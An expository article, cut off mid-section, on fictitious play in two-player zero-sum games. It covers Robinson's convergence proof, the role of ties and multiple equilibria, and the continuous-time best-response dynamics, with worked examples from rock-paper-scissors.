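# Fictitious play and its smoothed variants in zero-sum games: convergence when all players learn by the same rule

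## Zero-sum games and rules for learning to play them

Fictitious play is a rule for playing a game repeatedly. In each round, a player forecasts the opponent's play as the average of their past actions and picks the action that does best against that forecast. George W. Brown proposed the procedure in a 1949 RAND report as a way of solving zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that if both players follow the rule in such a game, the averages of their past actions approach an equilibrium. Later researchers smoothed the rule, reduced the information it needs and extended it to games that move between states. Nearly all their convergence proofs for zero-sum games assume that both players learn by the same rule with the same parameters, and how reasonable that assumption is depends heavily on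 who the players are supposed to be.

### Payoffs, mixed strategies and the value

A single table of numbers, the payoff matrix A, describes a two-player zero-sum game. The row player picks a row i, the column player picks a column j at the same moment, and the column player pays the row player the entry aᵢⱼ. She wants large entries and he wants small ones; a negative entry means that she pays him. In rock-paper-scissors the matrix is:

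| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A smaller game, with 2 and 1 on the diagonal, is easier to solve by hand. The row player wins if the two choices match, and a match on action 1 pays double:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 2 | 0 |
| **Action 2** | 0 | 1 |

In both games a player does badly if the opponent can predict their choice, so randomising helps. A mixed strategy is a list of probabilities, one for each action; the row player's is x and the column player's is y. The row player's expected payoff is xᵀAy, the average of the entries of A weighted by the probability of each pair of actions. The vector Ay lists her expected payoff from each row against y, and Aᵀx lists the column player's expected loss from each column against x. A best response is an action with the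 highest expected payoff against a given strategy of the opponent. For her it is a row with the largest entry of Ay, and for him it is a column with the smallest entry of Aᵀx. Several actions may tie.

Robinson's paper opens with an inequality that holds for every pair of strategies:

minⱼ (Aᵀx)ⱼ ≤ xᵀAy ≤ maxᵢ (Ay)ᵢ

The middle term is a weighted average of the numbers on the left and also of those on the right, so it is at least the smallest number on the left and at most the largest on the right. The left side is the worst expected payoff x can receive, and the right side is the best expected payoff available against y. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, states that for some pair (x\*, y\*) both sides equal the same number v, called the value of the game. The row player gets at least v on average by playing x\*, whatever the column player does, and the column player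 can keep her average payoff to at most v by playing y\*. Such a pair is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by deviating alone.

In the diagonal game, suppose the column player chooses action 1 with probability q. The row player then earns 2q from action 1 and 1 − q from action 2. The column player wants the larger of these to be as small as possible, which happens when they are equal, at q = 1/3, where both are 2/3. The same calculation for the row player gives the same answer, so the value is 2/3 and each player chooses action 1 with probability 1/3. The row player uses the row with the larger payoff less often because, if she chose it with probability above 1/3, the column player would avoid column 1. In rock-paper-scissors, each action has probability 1/3 and the value is 0.

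To measure how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, use the standard yardstick, the duality gap:

Gap(x, y) = maxᵢ (Ay)ᵢ − minⱼ (Aᵀx)ⱼ

The duality gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly at equilibrium. Adding and subtracting xᵀAy splits it into what the row player could gain by switching to a best response and what the column player could save by doing so. A gap of 0.01 therefore means that neither has more than 0.01 to gain. If both players choose their actions by tossing fair coins in the diagonal game, the row player's expected payoff is 0.75. Her payoff would rise to 1 if she alone switched to always playing action 1, and it would fall to 0.5 if he alone switched to always playing action 2, so the gap is 0.5.

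### What a player learns from

Anyone who knows the payoff matrix can compute the equilibrium directly by linear programming. A player can instead apply a learning rule in each round. The rule is a function that turns what the player has seen so far into a mixed strategy for the next round.

Most rules boil the past down to a short summary. The commonest is the empirical frequency, the share of past rounds in which each action was played. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, give the example of an opponent whose first five throws are rock, scissors, paper, rock, paper. The frequencies are 0.4 for rock, 0.4 for paper and 0.2 for scissors. Paper is the best response to them, with an expected payoff of 0.2, while scissors breaks even and rock loses 0.2. Instead of storing the whole record a player can update a running belief,

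new belief = old belief + α × (latest action − old belief),

where the step size α is the weight on the newest observation. A step size of 1/t in round t reproduces the plain average. If α shrinks more slowly than that, recent rounds count for more than early ones.

Learning rules differ in how much a player must observe. Under a belief-based rule, she knows her own payoff matrix and sees the opponent's actions, so after every round she can work out what each of her actions would have earned. Under a payoff-based rule, she sees only the payoff of the action she took, so she has to keep trying all her actions to learn what they earn. Arslantas, Yuceel and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence of Heterogeneous Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, also treat the cases in between, where a player sees the opponent's action in some rounds but not others, for example because messages get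 lost or something blocks the line of sight.

Neither kind of rule uses the opponent's payoffs, so both are uncoupled, a term from Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*. They studied continuous-time rules under which each player's strategy changes smoothly, depending only on the current strategies and that player's own payoffs. They proved that no such rule converges to equilibrium in every game, or even in every game with a single equilibrium, which explains why so much of this literature keeps to special classes of games.

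The proof relies on the fact that an uncoupled rule cannot depend on the opponent's payoffs. If a player is already at her only best response, one can change the opponent's payoffs so that the current pair of strategies is the equilibrium of a new game. In that game, the rule must leave her strategy unchanged. Her own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also leave her strategy unchanged in the original game. Hart and Mas-Colell construct games in which this constraint makes the true equilibrium unstable.

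The argument does not apply to zero-sum games. Each player's payoffs are the negative of the other's, so changing one player's payoffs also changes the other's. Hart and Mas-Colell list two-player zero-sum games among the families in which uncoupled rules converge, and give this as the reason.

A player who knows her own matrix therefore knows the whole game, and could solve it and play x\* from the start. One reason to learn instead is that x\* guarantees the value of the game but may earn no more than that, even against a weak opponent. In the diagonal game it earns exactly 2/3 against every opponent, and in rock-paper-scissors it earns 0. Shoham and colleagues point out, with some humour, that the winners of rock-paper-scissors tournaments are never equilibrium players. The man who beat a field of 495 in Toronto in 2005 said that he read his competitors' minds. Shoham and colleagues still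 expect two players who repeat the game long enough to drift towards the equilibrium.

### Actions, strategies and averages

Learning may "converge" in the players' actions, the mixed strategies they draw those actions from, or the averages of the actions over time.

Convergence of actions is the most demanding, because the players must repeat the same pair of actions from some round on. Fudenberg and Kreps (1992) show in *Learning Mixed Equilibria* that if fictitious play settles on one pair of actions, that pair is a Nash equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors and the diagonal game have no equilibrium without randomising, so the actions cannot settle in either game.

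Swenson, Kar and Xavier (2015), in *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play*, distinguish strong from weak convergence. Convergence is strong if the probabilities that the players use in each round approach the set of equilibria, and weak if only the empirical frequencies do. Fictitious play converges weakly in zero-sum games. A player whose belief is close to a mixed equilibrium but not exactly on it usually has a single best response, and she plays it with certainty. As she switches between actions, their frequencies approach equilibrium, but the strategy she uses in each round does not.

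How much a player loses this way depends on whether the opponent notices the pattern. Suppose the column player in the diagonal game repeats the sequence 2, 2, 1 forever. His frequencies are exactly those of the equilibrium, but an opponent who spotted the pattern would match him every time and collect 1 + 1 + 2 in every three rounds, an average of 4/3 per round, which is twice the value of the game.

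Fudenberg and Kreps raise the related objection that two players who choose independently can end up with strongly correlated actions. In their clearest example, which is not zero-sum, the players earn 2 and 1 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. They start with the same beliefs, so they always make the same choice and both earn zero in every round. Their frequencies nevertheless approach those of a mixed equilibrium in which each would earn 2/3 on average. In rock-paper-scissors, fictitious play leads to a milder correlation for most starting beliefs. Draws all but disappear and the six decisive outcomes each occur in a sixth of the rounds, whereas at equilibrium a third of all rounds would be draws.

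Different kinds of convergence can also require different amounts of memory. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, studied players who can randomise and remember past rounds. Players who recall only a fixed number of past rounds can follow an uncoupled rule that brings the frequencies close to equilibrium in every game with bounded payoffs. Making the round-by-round probabilities converge requires a finite memory that can store more than the last few rounds of play.

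In zero-sum games, a fairly simple change to fictitious play strengthens weak convergence to strong convergence. Swenson and colleagues let each player make a best response in round t with probability 1/tʳ and otherwise draw an action from the empirical frequencies of her own past best responses. With r = 1/4, the probability of making a best response falls to 1/10 by round 10,000. For any r between 0 and 1/2, the strategies themselves approach equilibrium with probability one. The proof requires the two players to have made nearly the same number of best responses by any late round, which holds because they use the same r. If their values of r differed, the ratio between the counts would grow without limit and this step would fail.

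### Playing both sides, or facing an opponent

Learning is homogeneous if both players use the same rule with the same parameters, such as the step size or the temperature, which sets how far a smoothed best response departs from the exact one. It is heterogeneous if the rule or any parameter differs. Players who learn homogeneously can still behave differently, since one maximises and the other minimises, and they may have different numbers of actions. Arslantas and colleagues also count differences in what the players can observe as heterogeneity.

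When the goal is to compute an equilibrium, the condition that all players learn by the same rule is easy to meet, because one program plays both sides and using the same rule for both is simplest. Weak convergence is also enough, since the averages are the output and the payoffs earned during the run don't matter. The lecture notes *Approximating the Solution* recommend fictitious play for this purpose. It is slower than the simplex method on small problems, but it gives an upper and a lower bound on the value of the game after every round, so the user can stop whenever the bounds are close enough. In their worked example, a three-by-three game with value 0.5, the first 15 rounds place the value between 0.385 and 0.5.

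Fudenberg and Kreps note that fictitious play began as a method for computing equilibria, or perhaps as a picture of how one player thinks before the game starts, and was only later read as an account of how people behave. Shoham and colleagues make the same distinction for the whole field, separating the use of learning rules to compute equilibria from describing how people or animals learn and from advising a player how to do well against the opponents she will actually meet. They observe that most results cover self-play, where everyone uses the procedure under study, and ask whether there is any better reason for this than technical convenience.

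The assumption that independent players learn by the same rule is substantive. Young (2016) writes in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning* that when two players study each other, "the act of learning changes the thing to be learned". A player using fictitious play assumes that the opponent draws from a fixed mixed strategy, which is false if the opponent is also learning. Fudenberg and Kreps ask why a player should think a rival is so different from himself. This inconsistency remains in the homogeneous theorems, which describe what happens when both players make the same mistake in the same way.

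Two opponents are not obliged to use the same step size. In a zero-sum game one side's gain is the other's loss, so agreeing on a common step size would help an adversary, and a player may be unable to find out what step size the adversary uses. Arslantas and colleagues make this case for competitive settings in general and add laboratory evidence. In Cheung and Friedman's 1997 experiments on repeated games, subjects differed considerably in how much weight they gave to recent rounds relative to older ones, which means, in the terms used here, that they had different step sizes.

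## Fictitious play and Robinson's proof that it converges

A player who uses fictitious play only has to keep a tally of the opponent's past actions. Let Xₜ list how often the row player has chosen each row in the first t rounds, and let Yₜ list how often the column player has chosen each column. The empirical frequencies are then Xₜ/t and Yₜ/t. Both tallies start at zero, and round t + 1 goes as follows:

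- The row player picks a row i with the largest entry of AYₜ, and Xₜ₊₁ = Xₜ + eᵢ.
- The column player picks a column j with the smallest entry of AᵀXₜ, and Yₜ₊₁ = Yₜ + eⱼ.

Here eᵢ is a list with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, so each update adds one to a single count. Abernethy and colleagues write the rule in this form. Entry i of AYₜ is the score of row i, the total row i would have earned against the columns played so far. Entry j of AᵀXₜ is the score of column j, the total the column player would have paid by always playing column j. Dividing the scores by t does not change their order, so the row with the highest score is also the best response to the opponent's frequencies.

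In this version the players choose simultaneously, but Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out that they take turns in Brown's 1951 paper and in his earlier RAND report, *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions* (1949). The row player chooses first, and the column player adds her choice to his tally before he responds, so he uses AᵀXₜ₊₁ instead of AᵀXₜ. In rock-paper-scissors, he would answer an opening rock with paper in the same round, and she would reply with scissors in the next. Brown mentioned simultaneous updating only briefly in the 1949 report, as a minor variant, but Berger found that the later literature had dropped the alternating form. Robinson proved her theorem for both forms and remarked that the alternating one seemed to converge faster in numerical examples.

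Players may also start with beliefs, usually represented as imaginary rounds added to the tally. A player who expects the opponent to mix evenly between two columns, and trusts this as much as ten observations, starts with a tally of (5, 5). The first real observation then moves her belief only 1/11 of the way toward the observed column. The imaginary rounds stay in the tally, but their share of it shrinks as play continues.

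If several actions tie for the best score, the player may choose any of them. In the first round the tallies are empty, so all actions tie and the player can start with any of them.

### The rule in rock-paper-scissors

Suppose that both players start with empty tallies and break ties in favour of the lowest-numbered action, where rock is 1, paper is 2 and scissors is 3. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, gives exact formulas for this run. Since A = −Aᵀ, the game looks the same from both sides, and the players always make the same choice. Every round is therefore a draw, whereas from most other starting points draws become rare. One tally and one list of scores describe both players:

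| Round | Score of rock | Score of paper | Score of scissors | Both play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Rock (tie) |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Paper |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | Paper |
| 4 | −2 | 1 | 1 | Paper (tie) |
| 5 | −3 | 1 | 2 | Scissors |
| 6 | −2 | 0 | 2 | Scissors |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | 2 | Scissors |
| 8 | 0 | −2 | 2 | Scissors |
| 9 | 1 | −3 | 2 | Scissors |
| 10 | 2 | −4 | 2 | Rock (tie) |

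After nine rounds the counts are 1, 3 and 5. The highest score is 2, so the best response to these frequencies earns 2/9 per round. The column player could gain just as much by switching, so the duality gap is 4/9.

Seven rocks, nine papers and eleven scissors follow, and every later run is again two rounds longer than the one before it. After t = 9k² rounds the players have gone through the three actions k times. Wang's formulas give counts of 3k² − 2k, 3k² and 3k² + 2k, and scores of 2k, −4k and 2k. The gap is then

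2 × 2k / 9k² = 4/(9k) = 4/(3√t).

It is 2/9 after 36 rounds and about 0.044 after 900, when the counts are 280, 300 and 320. It takes about 17,800 rounds to fall to 0.01.

The table also shows why the players keep cycling. While both play scissors, the score of scissors stays constant because scissors earns nothing against itself, while the score of rock rises by one per round and the score of paper falls by one. The players switch to rock once its score catches up, and the score of paper then starts to rise. By then paper is far behind, and the longer the run of scissors lasted, the longer paper takes to recover.

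The averages still settle. The nth run lasts 2n − 1 rounds, so the first n runs take n² rounds. A run that ends around round t therefore lasts about 2√t rounds, or about 2/√t of all rounds so far. The run that ends in round 900, for example, lasts 59 rounds, or 6.6% of the total. Each run moves the frequencies towards the action that the players are repeating, but by less than the run before. In *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*, Cloud, Wang and Kerr (2022) plot the resulting path, which slowly spirals in towards the equilibrium. The path kept the same general shape in 10,000 simulations with ties broken at random.

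Players who open differently also converge slowly. In an example from the lecture notes *Fictitious Play*, the row player starts with rock and the column player with scissors, and none of the first four rounds is a draw. After 1,000 rounds, the row player's frequencies are 0.35, 0.32 and 0.33, and the column player's are 0.31, 0.35 and 0.34.

### Robinson's proof

Brown had only conjectured that the method works in every zero-sum game. In her proof, Robinson writes V(t) for the list of row scores and U(t) for the list of column scores, and follows the difference between the highest row score and the lowest column score:

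D(t) = max V(t) − min U(t)

If the tallies start at zero, D(t) is t times the duality gap, so proving convergence means showing that D(t)/t goes to zero. D(t) may still grow without limit. In the rock-paper-scissors run, it equals 4√t/3 at the end of each full cycle, so D(t)/t at those times is 4/(3√t), which goes to zero.

Robinson allows the scores to start from values other than zero, because her proof cuts a run in the middle and treats what follows as a new run. She calls a pair of sequences (U, V) a vector system for A if it meets two conditions. At the start, the lowest entry of U must equal the highest entry of V. Each round must then add to U a row of A that has the highest score in V, and add to V a column that has the lowest score in U. The starting condition excludes very little, because adding the same number to every entry of U changes nobody's choice, and some such number always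 makes the condition hold.

A row is eligible in a stretch of rounds if it has the highest score at some point in the stretch, and a column is eligible if it has the lowest.

Suppose first that every row and every column is eligible in a stretch of T rounds, and let a be the largest absolute value of any entry of A. Each score changes by at most a per round. The column with the highest score at the end of the stretch had the lowest score at some point during it. Since then its score has risen by at most aT, and the lowest score has fallen by at most aT, so at the end all column scores lie within 2aT of one another. The same holds for the row scores.

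To compare the two lists, Robinson uses the fact that they come from the same matrix. For any frequencies x and y, the smallest entry of Ay is at most xᵀAy, which is at most the largest entry of Aᵀx. The lowest row score is therefore never above the highest column score. Putting the three facts together gives

max V ≤ min V + 2aT ≤ max U + 2aT ≤ min U + 4aT,

so D is at most 4aT at the end of the stretch, however large it was at the beginning.

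Now suppose that some row is not eligible in the stretch. The row player never chooses it, so the players act as if the row did not exist. They are using fictitious play on a smaller matrix, starting from the scores they had when the stretch began. After a shift by a constant, those scores are a valid start for a vector system of the smaller matrix, and D grows during the stretch by exactly the value it reaches in the smaller game after T rounds. The same argument applies to a column that is not eligible.

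This allows a proof by induction on matrix size. In a one-by-one game U and V are always equal, so D is zero. For a larger matrix, suppose the theorem holds for every matrix obtained by deleting rows or columns. For any ε > 0, there is then a T such that D is below εT/2 after T rounds in all the smaller games, from any start. Every stretch of T rounds in which some row or column is not eligible therefore adds less than εT/2 to D.

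The last step is to cut a long run of t rounds into stretches of length T, with any odd rounds left over at the beginning, and to find the last stretch in which everything was eligible. At the end of that stretch D was at most 4aT, and each later stretch added less than εT/2. Hence

D(t) < 4aT + εt/2.

If there is no such stretch, the leftover rounds contribute at most 2aT and the same bound holds. When t ≥ 8aT/ε, we have 4aT ≤ εt/2, so D(t) is below εt. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, D(t)/t goes to zero.

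In the rock-paper-scissors example, D stays constant while the players repeat an action and rises only when a run of repeats is about to end. In the middle of a run, only one row and one column are eligible, so the game is in effect a single cell. The runs keep getting longer, so for any fixed T, most stretches of T steps eventually fall inside a run and add nothing to D.

The gap is zero only at equilibrium and varies continuously with the frequencies, so as it vanishes, the frequencies get arbitrarily close to the set of equilibria. The gap need not fall in every round, however. In the worked example in *Approximating the Solution*, the lower bound on the value reaches 0.385 in round 13 and drops back to 0.286 in round 14. Daskalakis and Pan (2014) note in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* that the induction yields only a slow convergence rate, because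 reducing an m-by-n matrix to a single cell takes m + n − 2 deletions.

### Which conditions matter

Robinson's proof requires a finite game because it uses induction on the number of rows and columns. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) treats the choice of a policy as a game between a policymaker and nature. Nature's possible states form a continuum, so the paper replaces them with a finite grid before it applies the theorem.

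The game must also be zero-sum. If each player had a separate payoff matrix, nothing would link the row scores to the column scores, and the bound of 4aT would fail. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes a three-by-three variation on rock-paper-scissors, found by Lloyd Shapley, that is not zero-sum and in which fictitious play never converges to an equilibrium. *On the convergence of fictitious play* (1998) shows that in non-zero-sum games, fictitious play in general cannot converge in cycles to an equilibrium in which both players mix more than two actions. It does converge this way in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, so its behaviour there depends heavily on the zero-sum payoffs.

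Robinson's proof requires exact best responses, because it defines eligibility by the highest or lowest score. Cloud and colleagues relaxed this requirement. They count a row as eligible if it could have the highest score after changes to the scores that are each smaller than the largest entry of the matrix. Robinson's proof still works with this definition, though the constants change. The tolerance applies to total payoffs, so the tolerance for average payoffs shrinks like 1/t. After 1,000 rounds, a player's error in judging an average payoff must be less than a thousandth of the largest entry. Cloud and colleagues needed the extension for a variant of fictitious play in which each player works out the opponent's next best response and adds it to the tally before choosing.

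The proof also relies on every past round having the same weight. Each round adds one row and one column of A to the scores, so a stretch of T rounds can change each score by at most aT, whether it comes early or late. If the players gave recent rounds extra weight, this bound would no longer hold.

This requirement comes from Robinson's method of proof, and the result holds without it. In 2006, Leslie and Collins defined a broader class of rules called generalised weakened fictitious play. *A Generalized Extensive-Form Fictitious Play Algorithm* (2023) and *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2024) both describe it. The step size may follow any sequence that shrinks to zero but has an infinite sum. Best responses may be slightly wrong if the errors vanish over time, and random disturbances are allowed if they average out. Every such process converges to the set of equilibria in a two-player zero-sum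 game. Steps of 1/t and 1/√t both qualify, but steps of 1/t² do not, because their sum is finite and beliefs could stop changing before they got near equilibrium. A constant step of 0.1 fails because it never shrinks. The definition uses a single sequence of step sizes for the whole process, so it does not cover two players who each use their own.

Robinson's theorem allows the players to differ in some ways. They may break ties by different rules, or by no fixed rule. They may also start from different beliefs and hold them with different degrees of confidence, because a vector system can start from any scores once they have been shifted. Suppose that the row player begins with an empty tally and the column player with ten imaginary rounds. In round t her step size is 1/t and his is 1/(t + 10), so she always reacts more strongly than he does, but the ratio between the two step sizes approaches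 1. Robinson's proof does not cover step sizes whose ratio stays away from 1.

Ties can prevent convergence outside zero-sum games. Berger recalls that an early proof of convergence for two-by-two games relied on a particular way of breaking ties, and that Monderer and Sela later found a two-by-two game in which the beliefs need not converge. In a zero-sum game, the frequencies approach the set of equilibria however ties are broken, but ties can affect where in that set they go.

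### Games with several equilibria

Robinson's theorem guarantees that the distance between the players' frequencies of play and the set of equilibria goes to zero. The lecture notes *Fictitious Play* state it as convergence to an optimal strategy, which is correct if the game has only one equilibrium. If the game has several, the frequencies may keep moving within the set. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, shows that in some games they must keep moving.

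Moon first shows the effect of ties in a game where the row player has two rows, the column player has one column, and every payoff is zero. Both rows always tie, and every mixture of them is an equilibrium strategy. If the row player always takes the lowest index, her frequencies are (1, 0) forever. If she tosses a fair coin, they converge to (1/2, 1/2). Under a less natural tie rule, they never converge. She plays row 2 first and row 1 second. After that, she writes the share of rounds in which she has played row 2 as a fraction in lowest terms, and plays row 2 next if the numerator is odd and row 1 if it is even. The share is then 1/2 after 2, 4, 8 and 16 rounds and 2/3 after 3, 6, 12 and 24 rounds, and it keeps moving back and forth between these values.

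This wandering is entirely due to the tie rule, and a sensible rule would stop it. Moon's main example is a game in which no tie rule helps:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

With only the first two columns, this would be a matching game with value 1/2, and the row player would have to mix evenly. With column 3, the column player loses 1/4 whatever she does, so he always plays it and the value falls to 1/4. If she plays row 1 with probability p, his expected losses from the three columns are p, 1 − p and 1/4. Column 3 is a best response when p is between 1/4 and 3/4, and every p in that interval is an equilibrium strategy for her.

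If both players start with empty tallies and break ties by lowest index, the first twelve rounds already take row 1 from a share of 1 down to a share of 1/4. From then on the share swings between the two ends of the interval:

| After round | Share of row 1 | Share of column 3 | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1/4 | 58% | 0.229 |
| 48 | 3/4 | 79% | 0.073 |
| 156 | 1/4 | 90% | 0.034 |
| 480 | 3/4 | 96% | 0.013 |

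The gap shrinks and the column player settles on column 3, as Robinson's theorem requires, but the row player's frequencies oscillate forever, each swing taking three times as many rounds as the one before. Moon observed the same oscillation over 10,000 rounds with ties broken at random.

Moon's theorem covers a whole class of such games. It assumes the following:

- Neither player has a strictly dominated action, meaning one that some other strategy beats against everything the opponent can do. This costs little generality, because players stop using dominated actions after finitely many rounds.
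- The row player's equilibrium strategies form a set of positive measure. In the example this is an interval and not a single point. With three rows it would be a patch with an area, and a line segment would not be enough.
- Every one of her equilibrium strategies gives positive probability to every row.
- Her frequencies start outside the set of equilibrium strategies, which they do automatically if the tallies start empty.

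Under these assumptions the row player's frequencies cannot converge to any point, whatever the tie rule.

The proof starts by showing that such a game must have a column like column 3, whose entries all equal the value v. If the row player uses an equilibrium strategy in the interior of the set, at least one column gives the column player a loss of exactly v. The row player can shift her probabilities slightly in any direction and still be at equilibrium, so the loss from this column cannot fall below v in any direction. Because the loss is linear in her probabilities, it must then be constant, so all the entries of the column equal v. Moon also shows that always playing this column is the column player's only equilibrium strategy.

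The rest of the argument treats the interior of the set and its boundary separately. While the row player's frequencies are in the interior, the column player's only best response is the safe column. The safe column adds the same amount v to all the row player's scores, so the differences between them don't change and she keeps the same best responses. In the example, she repeats one row until her frequencies leave the interval. She could stay inside only if all her scores were exactly tied, which would let her divide her rounds among the rows in a constant ratio. Moon proves that such a tie never occurs inside the set if she starts outside it. In the run above, her two scores are tied after rounds 15, 50 and 159, when the share of row 1 is 0.200, 0.760 and 0.245, each time just outside the interval.

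The assumption about the start is therefore necessary. If the column player initially believes that the row player mixes evenly, he plays column 3 from the first round on, and her scores stay tied forever. She can then keep her frequencies at one half by alternating between the rows.

The boundary case requires counting the rounds in which the column player deviates from the safe column. In the example, suppose the share of row 1 converged to 3/4. Near that point column 1 is far from optimal for him, so he would deviate only to column 2, and he would have to keep deviating forever because the frequencies cannot stay in the interior. Every deviation to column 2 raises the score of row 2 and leaves row 1 further behind. Eventually row 1 would never again be a best response, which contradicts the limit of 3/4 because that limit requires the row player to play row 1 in three quarters of all rounds.

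Moon shows that with more rows, the deviations can never add the same amount to every row's score, even if they take turns favoring different rows, because a mixture of columns that did so would be a second equilibrium strategy for the column player. The scores must therefore spread apart in proportion to the number of deviations so far, while a single deviation can close the gap by only a fixed amount. If the frequencies converged, the row player would have to return to every row within a window of rounds proportional to the time elapsed. To bring the row furthest behind back to the top, the number of deviations would then have to grow by a larger factor in each window than the number of rounds does. Eventually there would be more deviations than rounds, which is impossible.

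Games outside these assumptions may behave either way. A game whose payoffs come from a continuous distribution has a single equilibrium, so the issue does not arise, but games with whole-number or other structured payoffs can easily have many. Moon simulated a game with three rows in which the equilibrium strategies form a line segment, which has no area. With random tie-breaking, the frequencies seemed to settle near the middle of the segment in some runs and drifted along it in others. Whether they converge is an open question.

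Someone who uses fictitious play to compute an equilibrium can still stop once the duality gap is small, even if the frequencies are about to move elsewhere. A player who does not know the matrix cannot calculate the gap, and might instead take learning to be complete once her own frequencies stop changing. Moon points out that in these games they never do, although they get arbitrarily close to the equilibrium set.

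## The continuous-time proof and how it carries over to actual play

Robinson's induction is tailored to fictitious play in zero-sum games. A more flexible proof replaces the rounds with continuous time, where a few lines of algebra show that the duality gap shrinks and how fast. Harris's *On the Rate of Convergence of Continuous-Time Fictitious Play* (1998) gave this argument for matrix games, as Josef Hofbauer had done in a 1995 preprint. *Best Response Dynamics for Continuous Zero-Sum Games* (Hofbauer and Sorin, 2006) extends it beyond matrices and traces an early version back to Brown. Carrying the result back to a game played in rounds is harder.

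### From averages to a differential equation

Let x be the row player's frequencies after t rounds. In round t + 1 she adds a best response b₁ to her tally, so

xₜ₊₁ − xₜ = (b₁ − xₜ) / (t + 1).

The frequencies cover a fraction 1/(t + 1) of the distance to b₁. If the rounds were infinitely short, this would become dx/dt = (b₁ − x)/t. The motion slows down only because the record of past play keeps getting longer, and measuring time on the logarithmic scale s = ln t removes that effect:

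x′ = b₁ − x and y′ = b₂ − y.

Here ′ is the rate of change with respect to s, b₁ is a best response to y, and b₂ is a best response to x. These equations are called the best-response dynamics. If several actions tie for best, b₁ may be any mixture of them. Going from round 100 to round 1,000 takes about 2.3 units of s, the same as going from round 1,000 to round 10,000.

While the best responses stay the same, x moves straight toward b₁ and covers 63% of the remaining distance in each unit of s. x changes direction when y reaches a point where another row becomes the best response.

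### Why the gap falls

Write V for the duality gap (and no longer for Robinson's list of row scores). Since b₁ and b₂ are best responses,

V = b₁ᵀAy − xᵀAb₂.

Suppose for the moment that b₁ and b₂ do not change. Then

V′ = b₁ᵀAy′ − x′ᵀAb₂
= b₁ᵀA(b₂ − y) − (b₁ − x)ᵀAb₂
= b₁ᵀAb₂ − b₁ᵀAy − b₁ᵀAb₂ + xᵀAb₂
= −V.

The term b₁ᵀAb₂, the row player's payoff when both players best-respond, appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels.

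The result holds even though the best responses change over time. Suppose b₁ is a best response at time t. If we hold b₁ fixed, the highest available payoff minus the payoff of b₁ is zero at t and never negative at any other time. A smooth quantity has zero slope at its minimum, so at t the highest payoff and the payoff of b₁ change at the same rate. This reasoning fails only at moments when the highest payoff has a kink. Those moments have total length zero and V never jumps, so they contribute nothing to the change in V.

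The solution of V′ = −V is V(s) = e⁻ˢV(0). Because s = ln t, the gap at original time t is its value at t = 1 divided by t. V is therefore a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every path outside the limit set, which here is the set of equilibria.

The diagonal game shows how regular the decline is. Suppose that both players' frequencies are even at time 1, when the gap is 0.5. Solving the equations by hand gives these switching points:

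| Time t | Row player's share of action 1 | Column player's share of action 1 | Best responses from then on | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | Row 1, column 2 | 0.500 |
| 1.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 | Row 2, column 2 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.167 | Row 2, column 1 | 0.167 |
| 3.75 | 0.267 | 0.333 | Row 1, column 1 | 0.133 |
| 4.125 | 0.333 | 0.394 | Row 1, column 2 | 0.121 |

The frequencies overshoot the equilibrium share of 1/3 in both directions, but the gap is exactly 0.5/t throughout. Just after time 1.5, both players move towards action 2, and that pair of actions pays 1. The row player's best available payoff is 2/3 and rises towards 1 at a rate of 1/3 per unit of s. The column player's lowest available loss is 1/3 and rises towards 1 at a rate of 2/3. The gap between them therefore falls at a rate of 1/3, equal to its current size.

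The cancellation requires the game to be zero-sum, so that the row player's payoff from (b₁, b₂) is the column player's loss and the same matrix appears in both terms. It also requires both averages to move at the same speed. If one moved faster, the two copies of b₁ᵀAb₂ would have different weights and part of the term would remain.

The calculation also gives the players' payoffs during play. The row player's highest available payoff, max Ay, changes at the rate b₁ᵀAb₂ − max Ay, so in original time t × max Ay grows at the rate b₁ᵀAb₂, which is her payoff at that moment. Her average payoff so far therefore approaches the same limit as max Ay, the value of the game. Hofbauer and Sorin prove the same for fictitious play in rounds. In a zero-sum game the players' choices can be correlated, as when every round of rock-paper-scissors is a draw, but their long-run average payoffs still approach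 the value. In the non-zero-sum example of Fudenberg and Kreps, by contrast, correlated choices keep both players' payoffs at zero.

Hofbauer and Sorin allow any continuous payoff function that is concave in x and convex in y. For these games they show V′ ≤ −V, so the gap falls at least as fast as 1/t. They do not assume that the game has a value. The gap can go to zero only if a value exists, so their argument is also a new proof of the minimax theorem.

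Continuous-time fictitious play also converges in some zero-sum games with more than two players. *Fictitious Play in Networks* (Ewerhart and Valkanova, 2016) studies networks in which each player plays two-person games with others. If the payoffs of the whole network sum to zero, play converges at a rate of 1/t, however large the network is. This guarantee does not extend to arbitrary zero-sum games among several players.

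### Shapley's game

Without the zero-sum property, the cancelled term remains. Let the row player's payoffs be A and the column player's payoffs be B, and let M be the sum of the highest payoffs available to the two players. The same steps as before give

M′ = b₁ᵀ(A + B)b₂ − M.

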